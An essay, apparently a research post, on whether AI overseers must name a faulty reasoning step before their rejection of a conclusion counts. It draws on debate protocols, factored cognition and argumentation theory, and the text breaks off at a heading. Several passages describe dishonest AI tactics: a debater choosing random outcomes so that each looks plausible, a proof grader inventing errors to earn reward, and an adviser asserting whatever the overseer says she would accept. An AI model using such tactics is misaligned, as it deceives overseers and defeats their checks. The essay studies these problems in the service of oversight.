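# Requiring an overseer to name the faulty step before rejecting a conclusion counts

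## When every step looks right and the conclusion looks wrong

People who oversee AI systems are starting to face conclusions that they could not have reached alone and cannot check from end to end. A common remedy is to split the reasoning into small steps and have a person judge each one separately. But the overseer, the person whose yes or no should decide the matter, can approve every step and still think the conclusion is wrong. Some procedures count that rejection only if the overseer names the faulty step. This requirement, called the locating rule here, is older than AI, and versions of it exist in logic, standards committees and courts.

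### A hospital policy in five steps

Here is an invented example. A hospital's AI adviser recommends ending the 2 a.m. round in which nurses wake stable patients to take their temperature and blood pressure. It gives four premises and one inference:

1. Patients recover more slowly when nurses wake them at night.
2. A patient whose readings have been steady for 24 hours rarely gets worse before morning.
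3. If such a patient does get worse, the bedside monitor usually sounds an alarm in time.
4. The nursing hours that the round takes up would prevent more harm if nurses spent them on unstable patients.
5. Given these four claims, the hospital should end the round for stable patients.

An administrator who worked nights as a nurse for twenty years goes through the list, agrees with each line, and then rejects the policy.

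She has four options. She can give up a premise, perhaps claim 3, because a monitor does not notice that a patient has become confused. She can keep the premises and reject the inference, because the claims concern average harm and the hospital may owe every patient a look during the night whatever the averages are. She can decide that her unease was only habit and accept the policy. Any of these three would leave her with consistent views. The fourth option, a holistic veto, is to keep agreeing with all five lines but reject the conclusion and decline to say which line is wrong.

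Someone who rejects a conclusion without disputing any of the steps is sometimes being irrational. But they may also be honestly reporting that they are sure something in the argument is wrong and can't say what. Other people can't tell the good vetoes from the bad ones, because an administrator who learned something real on the night shift will say the same thing as one who is protecting the night-shift budget.

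### How oversight methods produce the conflict

A person can keep five steps in mind at once, but much of what AI systems produce is too long for that. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Human reviewers would receive a conclusion that combines many smaller judgments. In one example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will feel very confident. If all ten share an unproven assumption, that confidence is misplaced, even though each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty.

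Many schemes for checking such work are based on factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions that different people or machines answer separately. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. Each copy also has 100 assistants, who have assistants of their own, and so on. The contributors do not know the big picture and do not need to know it to do their tasks.

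HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised form of this. The name is deliberately recursive because a person answers a question by consulting copies of the same person, who can consult further copies in the same way. The person at the top reads the answers that come back, but not all the work behind them.

Debate is more adversarial. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in short statements while a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The exchange follows only one path through the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One AI submits a large change to a program. The other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, then narrows the dispute to one call to a library, and finally to which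 version of the library the live system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

All of these methods replace a single judgment of the whole with many judgments of its parts, because an overseer's unaided judgment of the whole is unreliable when the work is this complicated. It would be odd, then, to let that same judgment overturn the result whenever the overseer dislikes it. But the overseer's reaction to the whole may be the only check left on how the parts fit together.

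An experiment on film reviews, which Ought published in 2020, shows how checking an argument step by step can miss a false conclusion. Experts who had read a whole review wrote a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Other people judged single steps without seeing the rest, and a claim failed if any step looked invalid. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic take on history, but the judges didn't notice that the argument lacked evidence for a political motive. A second expert was assigned to rebut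 the argument but could use only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

Under one setting of the scoring thresholds, nine of the 49 arguments in that experiment wrongly passed, and overlooked gaps in the evidence contributed to eight of those. Nobody had the job of reviewing the finished argument and objecting to it. A reviewer who could reject the argument as a whole might have caught some of these errors, but the experiment did not test that.

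### Three versions of the locating rule

The rule is fair only if an inference counts as a step. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, and *Debate update* reports that some arguments were misleading overall even though every claim in them was correct. The honest debater had to pick a claim to dispute, but none was false. To fix this, they added a question to each round about which answer the claims favour, so that the debater could dispute that instead. If the rule for overseers allows the same move, an overseer with no idea where the fault lies can always blame the last inference, so the rule must also specify whether that is enough.

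Versions of the rule differ in what happens when the overseer cannot name a faulty step. Under the strict version, the objection has no effect and the conclusion stands. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies with a shared rulebook, count ballots in much the same way. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Negative votes without a technical comment are not counted. Suppose 40 participating members vote and 11 of them, or 27.5%, vote against. The draft fails. But if two of the 11 sent no technical comment, the count becomes 9 against out of 38, a little under 24%, and the draft passes. This is still milder than requiring an overseer to name the faulty step, since a technical comment does not have to identify the one clause that is wrong.

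Under the suspensive version, a veto puts the conclusion on hold while others search for the fault. In the hospital, nurses would keep doing the 2 a.m. round while someone went through the records of patients who got worse at night. This is easier on the administrator, but the search needs a stopping point. If it finds nothing in three months, the hospital can either adopt the policy, which amounts to the strict version with a delay, or keep the round, which means the administrator had an ordinary veto from the start.

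Sociocracy 3.0, a collection of methods for group decisions, offers a compromise. A "concern" that lacks reasoning or evidence cannot block a proposal, but the group may still change the proposal in response or check more often how the agreement is working. The hospital could similarly end the round and review the results every week.

In the meta-level version, the overseer can either name a faulty step or endorse a meta-level rule, which is a general rule about whether to follow her judgment of the steps or of the whole argument when the two conflict. The administrator might propose always keeping existing practice on patient safety until a trial on one ward has gone well, however good the argument for change. The advantage of such a rule over a bare veto is that it also binds her in other cases, including those where she likes the AI's argument and hates the existing practice. This advantage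 shrinks if overseers can choose any rule they like, because "always follow my overall impression" is also a general rule.

No published AI oversight protocol appears to state in full the rule that a human overseer must name the faulty step before their rejection of a conclusion counts. The closest one, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), uses AI to check AI. The team trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing errors to justify it. They added a second model that checks whether the errors exist. When the system labels new proofs, a low score stands only if enough of the criticisms behind it survive this check. If no criticism survives, the proof counts as fully correct. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to human experts.

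The second model raised the average quality of the grader's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, by the second model's own rating, but the accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same. So the grader got better at identifying what was wrong with a proof without getting better at judging how bad the proof was. These look like separate skills, at least in this model, which is a reason to be wary of treating a failure to find the fault as evidence that there is none.

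Recent debate protocols have instead eased the burden on the critic. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the AI that made the argument has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the critic wins. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic attack the structure of the argument. Suppose an AI defends a statistical assumption by citing the 50 of 99 published papers that support it. The critic can win by showing that a single bad paper would flip the majority, without saying which paper is bad. In both protocols, though, the critic is an AI. The human still judges a small question at the end and cannot veto the whole argument.

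### Why require a location

The best reason for the rule is that it exposes prejudice and makes errors correctable. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and Irving and colleagues list this among the reasons debate might fail. The rule works against this bias. If the administrator says that claim 3 is false, someone can check by comparing the alarm logs with the patient records, which wouldn't be possible if she said only that she didn't like the policy. And if her real worry is the budget, she may struggle to find a line she can credibly attack.

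The overseer could still object to a step that looks right to her. If she has to name a fault to be heard, she has a motive to make one up, much as the grader in Shao and colleagues' work could. So the rule probably needs a second check on the faults people name, which takes time.

Correctability seems to me to avoid that problem when the fault is real. If the monitors do miss patients who are getting worse, the hospital can buy better ones and revisit every other policy that relied on them, whereas a bare veto stops one policy and leaves the bad premise in use elsewhere.

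Naming a step also commits the objector to that step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. That debater cannot switch to another line each time the opponent defends the current one, because they said this mistake was the first.

### Endless demands and objections without words

Suppose the administrator names claim 3. The AI adviser responds with five steps supporting it, and she accepts those too. Her objection to claim 3 has become a holistic veto of a smaller argument, so the locating rule requires her to name a step again. This is a regress, because each time she names a step, she has to name another in the argument for that step.

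Barnes and Christiano encountered a related problem. A dishonest debater could keep raising the same question, so that the debate never reached a point the judge could understand. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the next round should go, and ended the debate when neither would do so. This penalty is a practical way to stop the exchange, but it does not show who was right.

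The more principled answer is that the narrowing stops at a step so small that a person can see whether it is correct. This works for library versions but is less convincing for the research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, where some of the smallest questions are still matters of judgment that experts disagree on, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. In those cases the procedure ends up relying on the same sort of unexplained verdict that it disallowed for the conclusion.

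The other worry is that the rule is unfair to tacit objections, which rest on knowledge or experience that the person cannot put into words. Twenty years of night shifts may have taught the administrator something that none of the five lines mentions. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write a supporting argument that a layperson could check at every step. A strict requirement to name the faulty step discards justified confidence that can't be written out this way. Holacracy's *Facilitator Basics*, a guide to meetings under a system of company self-management, openly accepts this drawback. The facilitator may ask as many questions as it takes to understand the objection. But if the objector still cannot explain how it meets the criteria, the facilitator rules it invalid, even while believing that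 a valid objection exists.

Being more articulate would help some overseers name the faulty step, but not when an argument is too long for anyone to find its flaw or when no single step is faulty. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation with some randomness at every step. A dishonest AI could choose the random outcomes so that each is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, like a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. An honest opponent could sometimes point to a measurement that drifts implausibly, but the researchers doubt that such a measurement always exists. When it doesn't, an overseer who rejects the conclusion is right but has no faulty step to name.

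## Formal dialogues that make a critic withdraw a premise or accept the conclusion

Philosophers of argument wrote rules for the administrator's situation decades before anyone needed them for AI. Some of them design dialogue games, in which two players argue under fixed rules about what each may say next. J. D. Mackenzie published one called DC in 1979. He built it to study question-begging, which is using a disputed claim as a reason for itself, but it also includes a move for responding to a player who accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion.

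### Five moves and a public record

David Moore later amended DC for a computer tutor that would debate with students, and Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, set out the amended rules. The players take turns, and each turn is one of five moves:

- a statement ("P")
- a withdrawal ("no commitment to P")
- a question ("is it the case that P?")
- a challenge ("why P?")
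- a resolution demand ("resolve whether P"), which tells the other player to deal with a conflict in what they have accepted

Each player has a commitment store, a public list of the claims the player currently stands by, which need not match the player's private beliefs. Both lists start empty. When either player states something, it goes on both lists, so a player who disagrees has to object. A withdrawal takes the claim off the speaker's own list. A challenge does the same, and also puts the claim on the other player's list if it is not already there. When a player answers "why Q?" by stating P, both lists gain P and "if P then Q".

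A player may demand resolution only if the other player's list contains an immediate contradiction, or if the other player has withdrawn or challenged something that follows immediately from that list. The player who receives the demand must either withdraw one of the claims that cause the conflict or affirm the disputed consequence, and so cannot accept all the claims and still reject the conclusion.

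A consequence is immediate if it follows by a single pattern of argument that both players recognise as valid on sight. Mackenzie thought that researchers could list these patterns by observing which inferences people find it bizarre to doubt, and his original game forbids players to challenge those inferences. Because only immediate consequences count, the proponent of a long argument can't demand that a critic accept the final conclusion just because it follows from premises she granted at the start. The proponent must first get each intermediate conclusion onto her list of commitments.

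### The night round under DC's rules

The hospital argument can be cut down to three premises. W is the claim that waking stable patients slows their recovery. A is the claim that the monitor's alarm catches the patients who get worse. L is the claim linking them to the conclusion, that if W and A are both true, the hospital should end the 2 a.m. round. The conclusion, E, is that the hospital should end the round. Assume that both players immediately see that E follows from W, A and L.

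| What happens | Administrator's list afterwards |
|---|---|
| The adviser asks whether W is true, and she states W | W |
| The adviser asks whether A is true, and she states A | W, A |
| The adviser asks whether L is true, and she states L | W, A, L |
| The adviser states E | W, A, L, E |
| She withdraws E | W, A, L |
| The adviser makes a resolution demand | W, A, L |
| Either she withdraws A | W, L |
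| Or she affirms E | W, A, L, E |

The rules allowed her to withdraw E, but she can't leave her list unchanged after the demand. She may give up W or L instead of A. The demand is easy to meet because the rules don't require her to explain her choice or believe it is right. If she has no idea where the fault is, she can withdraw L, which amounts to blaming the last inference, or she can guess. The rules treat a guess the same as a diagnosis, so the hospital may end up replacing monitors that work.

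The exchange also doesn't have to end there. If she withdraws A, the adviser can state it again, which puts it back on her list. If she then challenges it, the adviser may reply that the manufacturer tested the alarms. That statement goes on her list, along with "if the manufacturer tested the alarms, they catch the patients who get worse". If she challenges A again, she is challenging an immediate consequence of her own list, and the adviser may make a new resolution demand. This is the regress from the hospital example, and DC has no rule that stops it. Moore and Hobbes count the lack of a fixed end as an advantage for teaching, since a debate can be worthwhile without a winner, but a hospital still has to decide whether to wake the patients.

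The rule that puts every statement on both lists causes a different problem. In *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) had two programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment under Moore's version of the rules, choosing at random among the legal moves. In one exchange, Chris asked whether capital punishment was acceptable, Simon said yes, and Chris said no. Both answers were now on Chris's list, so Simon could legally demand that Chris resolve the contradiction, even though the "yes" was Simon's own answer. Across four debates, the researchers judged 19 of 258 legal moves to be fallacious. They also thought the software referee was wrong in 24 of its 35 interventions, for example when it stopped a player from answering a question because the answer was already on both lists. They then proposed a revised game,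 DE, which did better.

Random programs will find loopholes that people might not, so the 19 bad moves are weak evidence of how often human players would cheat. But the exchange between Simon and Chris applies to oversight. If a procedure records that an overseer accepts whatever she did not object to, she can later be held to commitments she never made.

Moore also tried the game on people. After some training, participants debated capital punishment with a partner over remote terminals, each arguing for an assigned side. Moore and Hobbes report that the participants mostly understood the moves and seldom broke the rules, although they had trouble with challenges and occasionally misused the resolution demand. But none of them could accurately recall afterwards what was on the two lists, and a later version of the software displayed both on screen. An overseer who has approved hundreds of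 steps is unlikely to remember them any better, so she may not know that her rejection of a conclusion conflicts with a step she approved until someone shows her the record.

Some participants also disliked having to answer questions with only yes, no or "no commitment". The premises in the hospital case contain words like "rarely" and "usually", and Caminada explains in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* why such words matter for the resolution demand. In the example, someone predicts a tax cut. A critic gets them to agree that the cut would cause a budget deficit, then points out that deficits bring a fine from the European Union, which would use up the money. Under DC, a player who has accepted that deficits bring fines must withdraw that claim or accept that the fine will follow. In ordinary conversation, they could keep the claim as a general rule and argue that this case is an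 exception, because France and Germany also have deficits and the EU is unlikely to enforce the rule against both. The administrator might similarly want to say that the alarms normally catch trouble, but not when the trouble is confusion.

### When a critic also owes reasons

DC requires a critic to say which claim she gives up, but not why. In the conference paper *The burden of criticism*, the Groningen philosophers van Laar and Krabbe (2011) ask whether she owes reasons as well. In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. If Wilma only asks whether he is sure, she makes a pure challenge, which calls for an argument without indicating what kind would help. If she adds that arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus, she makes a bound challenge, and Bruce knows what he has to rule out.

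What Bruce may demand of her depends on the status of the claim she doubts. A presumption is a claim that both sides treat as settled until someone gives a reason to reopen it, either because they agreed on it at the start or because their setting takes it for granted, as biologists take it for granted that life needs phosphorus. A free concession is a claim that the critic merely let pass. Van Laar and Krabbe sort the proponent's possible demands like this:

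| The proponent's demand | Critic doubts a free concession, or a claim she never accepted | Critic doubts a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Explain your doubt | Allowed, but she may decline | Allowed, and she must answer |
| Argue for the opposite | Allowed only if she denied the claim, and then she must answer | Allowed only if she denied the claim, and then she must answer |
| Justify raising the matter at all | Not allowed | Allowed, and she must answer |

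Suppose the administrator doubts that the alarms catch trouble. If she had only let that claim pass, she may decline to explain her doubt when the adviser asks, though van Laar and Krabbe think a helpful answer is better because it brings the two sides closer to settling the matter. If the hospital's safety rules have relied on the alarms for years, the claim is a presumption and she has to explain. Refusing would be what they call the Fallacy of Thwarting, because she would have withdrawn an agreed starting point without telling the adviser where she now stands. She would not have to prove that the alarms fail unless she had said outright that they do.

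This division of labour seems sensible except when the critic doubts a conclusion. Van Laar and Krabbe hold that someone who has accepted an argument and then challenges its conclusion must also retract either a premise or the "connection premise", the claim that the premises together are a good reason for the conclusion. They consider it a fallacy not to do so. But when they sum up the critic's duty to give her reasons, they add "if available".

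These two demands fit badly together when an objection is tacit. The administrator's inability to explain herself may excuse her from giving reasons. But the duty to retract has no "if available" qualification, and she can't say where the argument goes wrong any better than she can say why. The paper's table also omits the qualification. So if she doubts a hospital presumption and can't say why, she commits the Fallacy of Thwarting according to the table but has done nothing wrong according to the paper's conclusion.

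Here too, she could blame the last inference by retracting the connection premise. If she can do so without any further obligation, the rule has hardly constrained her. If the premise is itself a presumption, she must give both an explanation and an argument for reopening it. How much she must do to object therefore depends heavily on who decided, before the discussion began, what counted as settled.

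Marcelo Dascal, a philosopher who responded to van Laar and Krabbe at the same conference, liked the idea of helpful critics but doubted that critics always have a duty to help. In what he calls a dispute, each side wants to win, and a critic who tells the other side how to overcome her objection defeats her own purpose. He thought this also applied to Karl Popper's account of science, where criticism aims to refute a theory by finding a contradiction. In his view, critics have the duty only in discussions whose rules provide for it. He also thought that most disagreements aren't a choice between yes and no, and that a critic's hints can lead to a proposal neither side started with. For instance, the hospital might keep the round only for patients at risk of confusion.

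Dascal's distinction matters for oversight because the overseer may not know which kind of debate she is in. An honest AI adviser could use her bound challenge to find the evidence she needs. But once she says that she would accept the policy if she knew the alarms detected confusion, an adviser trying only to get the policy adopted can claim that they do.

### Commitments nobody has stated

Krabbe (1999) had earlier addressed the retraction half of this problem in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*. Someone who never takes anything back is not a reasonable partner in a discussion, but taking back premises whenever the conclusion is unwelcome makes discussion pointless. Krabbe wants to allow retraction but attach consequences to it, mainly that one retraction can force others.

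In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter tells Olga that the good skating weather will last because the almanac predicts it, and he knows what the almanac says because John told him. Olga accepts John's report but hesitates when Peter asks whether she now agrees about the weather. Krabbe's rule then requires her to withhold agreement from at least one premise. She picks the claim that the almanac predicts good weather. Since that claim rests on John's report, she must also question either the report or the assumption that John is reliable. This search through the supporting arguments ends because Peter has given a limited number of them, but if he adds a new argument for trusting John, Olga has more to search.

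*Commitment in Dialogue*, a 1995 book by Douglas Walton and Krabbe that the paper summarises, describes a procedure for stand-offs. If one player thinks a claim clearly follows from what the other has accepted, and the other won't concede it, the first can call for a strict sub-debate in which nobody may retract anything. If the first player wins, the other has to concede the claim, and can take back the concession later only by giving up one of the starting points the winner used. So the administrator would get one more chance to defend her refusal, under tighter rules, before having to say what she gives up.

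The same book distinguishes light-side commitments, which a person takes on openly during a dialogue, from dark-side commitments, which others can only infer from the person's background or behaviour. A person may be unaware of their own dark-side commitments. Walton and Krabbe think that a good discussion can reveal them, and this is probably the most promising idea in this literature for handling tacit objections. The administrator may have believed for twenty years, without saying so, that a nurse should look at every patient during the night. An opponent who takes the time to ask about particular nights and patients might help her discover that belief, and with it her objection to the link between the premises and the policy.

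In Krabbe's own example, though, the proponent benefits. Olga questions whether the almanac is trustworthy, and Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusted it completely. She admits it. One rule that Krabbe considers would then bar her from retracting that trust for the rest of the dialogue. An AI adviser with access to the administrator's past decisions could similarly point out that she has relied on the alarms every day for years. Her trust in the alarms, which she had never examined, would then bind her more firmly than a belief she had stated.

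Macagno (2013), in *Commentary on: Jan Albert van Laar's "Criticism in need of clarification"*, treats presumptions as similar implicit commitments and thinks that anyone who retracts one must give reasons, even when the other speaker had no right to take the claim for granted. This seems too generous to that speaker, because an adviser could build many unstated assumptions into its argument and the overseer would have to give reasons for retracting each one.

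### Attacking the whole instead of a part

Computer scientists faced the same question when they built systems that weigh arguments against each other. The relevant systems belong to a family called ASPIC and build arguments from two kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. For example, if Bob attends conference A and he attends conference I, then he attends both. A defeasible rule holds normally. For example, if a conference accepts Bob's paper, he will normally attend. A critic can "undercut" a defeasible rule by arguing that it does not apply in the case at hand, which gives these systems what Caminada found missing in DC.

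A critic can also rebut an argument by arguing for the opposite of one of its conclusions. In ASPIC+, which uses restricted rebuttal, the critic can attack only conclusions drawn directly by a defeasible rule. ASPIC-, which uses unrestricted rebuttal, also lets the critic attack a conclusion drawn by a strict rule if an earlier step toward it used a defeasible rule.

Caminada, Modgil and Oren, in *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*, show the difference with a conversation about Bob. John says that Bob will attend both conferences this year, because both accepted his papers. Mary says that this is impossible, because his budget of £1,000 covers only one foreign trip. John's argument has three steps:

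1. Conference A accepted Bob's paper, so normally he will attend A.
2. Conference I accepted Bob's paper, so normally he will attend I.
3. He will attend A and he will attend I, so he will attend both.

Mary objects to the third line, but it follows strictly from the other two, so under restricted rebuttal she has to attack line 1 or line 2 instead. To attack line 1, she must say that Bob will attend I and therefore can't afford A, and to attack line 2 she must say the reverse. She doesn't know which conference he will choose. Caminada and colleagues object that nobody should have to commit to something they lack sufficient reason to believe.

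This is as clear a case against a strict locating rule as the literature offers. Mary knows that the conclusion is false and why, but not which step is faulty. Caminada and colleagues accept restricted rebuttal in a program that works out which arguments survive, since the program can construct both of Mary's possible attacks itself and nobody has to assert either. They object to it in conversations between people or agents who answer for what they say. Their objection also helps only critics who have an argument. Mary can cite a budget, but the administrator with twenty years of night shifts and an uneasy feeling has nothing comparable to offer.

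People's judgments seem to favour Mary. According to *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), a 2018 study by Yu, Xu and Liao found that unrestricted rebuttal is closer to how people evaluate arguments. That supports using it in tools that people have to argue with, though an attack that feels natural can still lead a system into error.

ABDA-NL, one of those tools, puts ASPIC- behind a plain-English interface. A language model translates a user's objection into a formal rule, the user confirms the translation, and a separate program works out what follows. One built-in scenario models *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, with 20 assumptions and 38 rules. A user can switch off any assumption and see which conclusions would change. Someone who rejects a conclusion without knowing why could use this to find the assumptions it depends on and examine them more closely,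 but the tool won't identify which of them is false.

### How unrestricted attack breaks closure, and the 2026 repair

A system that has recorded which arguments attack which needs a policy for deciding what to accept. The cautious policy, grounded semantics, starts with arguments that nothing attacks and adds only those that the already accepted arguments can defend. Suppose the system ranks Mary's claim about the budget as more reliable than John's claims about accepted papers. Grounded semantics then accepts that Bob will not attend both conferences and leaves undecided whether he will attend either one. That seems right for someone who knows that one of two claims is false but can't tell which.

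A bolder policy, preferred semantics, selects the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and together counter every attack from outside. There may be several such sets. Unrestricted rebuttal causes problems under this policy, as Cramer and Bhadra (2020) illustrate in *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"*. In their example, Harry, Sally and Tom all want to ride a tandem bicycle, and normally people get to do what they want. The tandem has two seats, so it follows strictly that if any two of them ride, the third does not.

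The three arguments that Harry rides, Sally rides and Tom rides don't attack each other directly. An argument outside this set attacks "Harry rides": Sally and Tom are riding, so Harry isn't. Under unrestricted rebuttal, "Harry rides" can attack that argument back, even though the outside argument reaches its conclusion by a strict rule. The same goes for Sally and Tom. The set therefore defends itself against all its attackers, and the system accepts that three people ride a bicycle with two seats.

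The system lacks what logicians call closure, which requires anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule to accept its conclusion too. It accepts that Harry and Sally ride without accepting that Tom doesn't. Like the administrator, it accepts every step but not what follows from them. Restricted rebuttal prevents this because "Harry rides" may not attack a strictly drawn conclusion, so the set of all three riders can't defend itself. Grounded semantics also prevents it, as Caminada and colleagues proved for systems that rank all their defeasible rules, but only by accepting no more than that all three want to ride and leaving undecided who gets on.

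To fix this, Cramer and Bhadra had the system track support as well as attack. When several arguments together lead to a conclusion by a strict rule, the system records that they jointly support it, and it cannot accept all of them without accepting the conclusion. In the bicycle case this leaves three acceptable sets, each with two riders. However, in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, Cramer and Friese (2026) found that the proof did not cover strict rules with no premises, and that closure could still fail with such rules.

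In their new system, rejecting a conclusion can lead to rejecting an argument that supports it. As before, an argument is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it. It is now also rejected if it helps to support a rejected conclusion, the system accepts all the other supporting arguments, and none of those is weaker than it. Cramer and Friese proved that this preserves closure and consistency under a version of preferred semantics. They also proved that two unrelated bodies of information can't affect each other's results. Earlier systems in the family had met some of these conditions, but each gave up undercutting attacks, preferences between rules, Mary's freedom to attack the whole or, in the case of ASPIC-, any policy bolder than grounded semantics.

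In the conversation about Bob, Mary can now attack only the claim that he will attend both conferences. If her argument prevails, the system rejects whichever of John's two claims it rates as less trustworthy. If it rates them equally, it offers two acceptable outcomes, each leaving out a different trip. The critic no longer has to locate the fault, because the system assigns it.

That would suit an overseer who can argue against a conclusion but can't find the faulty step. But the system assigns the fault to the weakest premise, which may be true. If the hospital's system ranks the claim about alarms above the claim about sleep and recovery, and the administrator wins her case against ending the round, the system will reject the claim about sleep and recovery even if the claim about alarms is the false one.

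## Lewis Carroll's tortoise and whether the demand for reasons ends

In the hospital dialogue, the administrator could always escape a resolution demand by withdrawing L, the claim that links the premises to the conclusion. A more stubborn critic would grant L too and still refuse to end the 2 a.m. round. Lewis Carroll invented such a critic in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue that shows how someone can answer every request to name the missing step and still never reach the conclusion.

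### A racecourse that gets longer

Achilles has just overtaken the tortoise, although Zeno's ancient paradox implies that he would first have to cover infinitely many distances. He explains that the distances kept shrinking. The tortoise asks what would have happened if they had kept growing, and offers to show him a course like that. It uses a small piece of Euclid's geometry, slightly reworded here:

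- A: Two things that both equal a third thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

A reader could refuse to accept Z because they doubt A or B, or because they accept both but doubt that Z follows. Achilles thinks either reader should give up Euclid and take up football. The tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it by logic to accept Z.

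Achilles asks the tortoise to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, provided he writes C in his notebook with the other premises. It then says that it might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows. So Achilles asks it to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts D as well. When Achilles says that Logic would now take it by the throat and make it accept Z, it replies that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, and dictates E. Some months later the notebook is nearly full, and the tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

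The tortoise obeys the locating rule, which is awkward for the rule. Each time, it identifies the inference from the premises so far to Z as the faulty step, and it drops the objection as soon as Achilles supplies the premise it asked for. But each added premise creates a new inference to doubt.

### A rule is not another premise

Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, counts at least four kinds of moral that readers have drawn from the story. A common one is that Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write C down as a premise. A premise is a claim to reason from, while a rule of inference permits the move from some claims to another. Adding claims doesn't produce that move, just as giving a beginner extra bishops doesn't teach them how a bishop moves. An essay in Epoché Magazine quotes the philosopher Peter Winch making a similar point, that learning to infer "is learning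 to do something".

Gilbert Plumer makes the same diagnosis for everyday arguments. A common standard is that an argument's premises should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Plumer thinks people create needless regresses when they add one of these requirements to the argument as a further premise. If the hospital's adviser adds the line "claims 1 to 4 are sufficient reason to end the round", someone can still ask whether the longer list is sufficient.

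*What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015) defends the more demanding view that someone who believes a conclusion because of some evidence needs to be justified in believing both the evidence and that it supports the conclusion. This seems right about oversight. An administrator who had checked four claims about sleep, alarms and staffing but had no idea whether they supported the policy would have little reason to approve it. She has to judge whether they support it, but the procedure doesn't have to record that judgment as a fifth premise and then require her to judge whether all five support the policy.

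A related puzzle, the adoption problem, shows why an extra premise sometimes can't help even a cooperative critic. Saul Kripke raised it in lectures in the 1970s, and Romina Padró developed it in a 2015 dissertation. Someone who never reasons from a general claim to a particular case might accept that every alarm on the ward works, but not conclude that the alarm at bed 4 works. If a colleague tells them that every general claim implies its particular cases, they can sincerely accept this too. But to use this general principle, they would have to apply it to the particular claim about alarms, which is the kind of step they don't take. Accepting the principle therefore can't get them to start reasoning this way, and anyone who already does has no need of it.

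The puzzle concerns only very basic patterns of reasoning. With some explanation, a person can learn to make or criticise most of the inferences that an AI overseer has to judge, such as the one from a safety test to a decision about deployment. But the puzzle is still a reason not to treat every disagreement about an inference as if it came from a missing line that the adviser can add for the overseer to approve.

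### Mackenzie's ban and its price

A hospital needs only a decision from the administrator, not belief in the conclusion. Mackenzie, who designed the dialogue game DC, answered the tortoise in *How to stop talking to tortoises* (1979) with a rule that nobody may challenge a basic inference. If the tortoise accepts premises A and B but withdraws the conclusion Z, a resolution demand makes it give up A or B, or affirm Z. It can't ask Achilles for C, because C states a basic inference that the rule protects from challenge, so the notebook stays at three lines.

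This costs nothing if the critic is being obtuse, but now and then a critic has a real quarrel with a basic inference. The philosopher Vann McGee published a possible case in 1985. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. A well-informed voter could accept two premises:

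1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

It seems to follow that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But the voter would reject that, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. The inference has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", which is among the most basic there are. Philosophers disagree about whether it fails here or the wording misleads. Either way, the voter has noticed a problem that Mackenzie's ban would not let her state. She would have to withdraw a premise that she has good reason to believe, and the record would then show the wrong fault.

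Cases like McGee's are rare, so a ban that covered only elementary logic would stop the tortoise's regress with little loss. The administrator could still withdraw assent to the link between average harm and what the hospital owes each patient, as long as the adviser has to state that link as a premise.

The ban does more harm as the list of inferences that people find it bizarre to doubt grows. In a hospital where nearly everyone goes from "the monitor is quiet" to "the patient is stable" without thinking, that inference might qualify. Someone who worked night shifts for twenty years and saw it fail would find it natural to doubt. A test based on what most people find obvious would rule out her objection because few people share her experience.

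### Looking for the fault inside the fault

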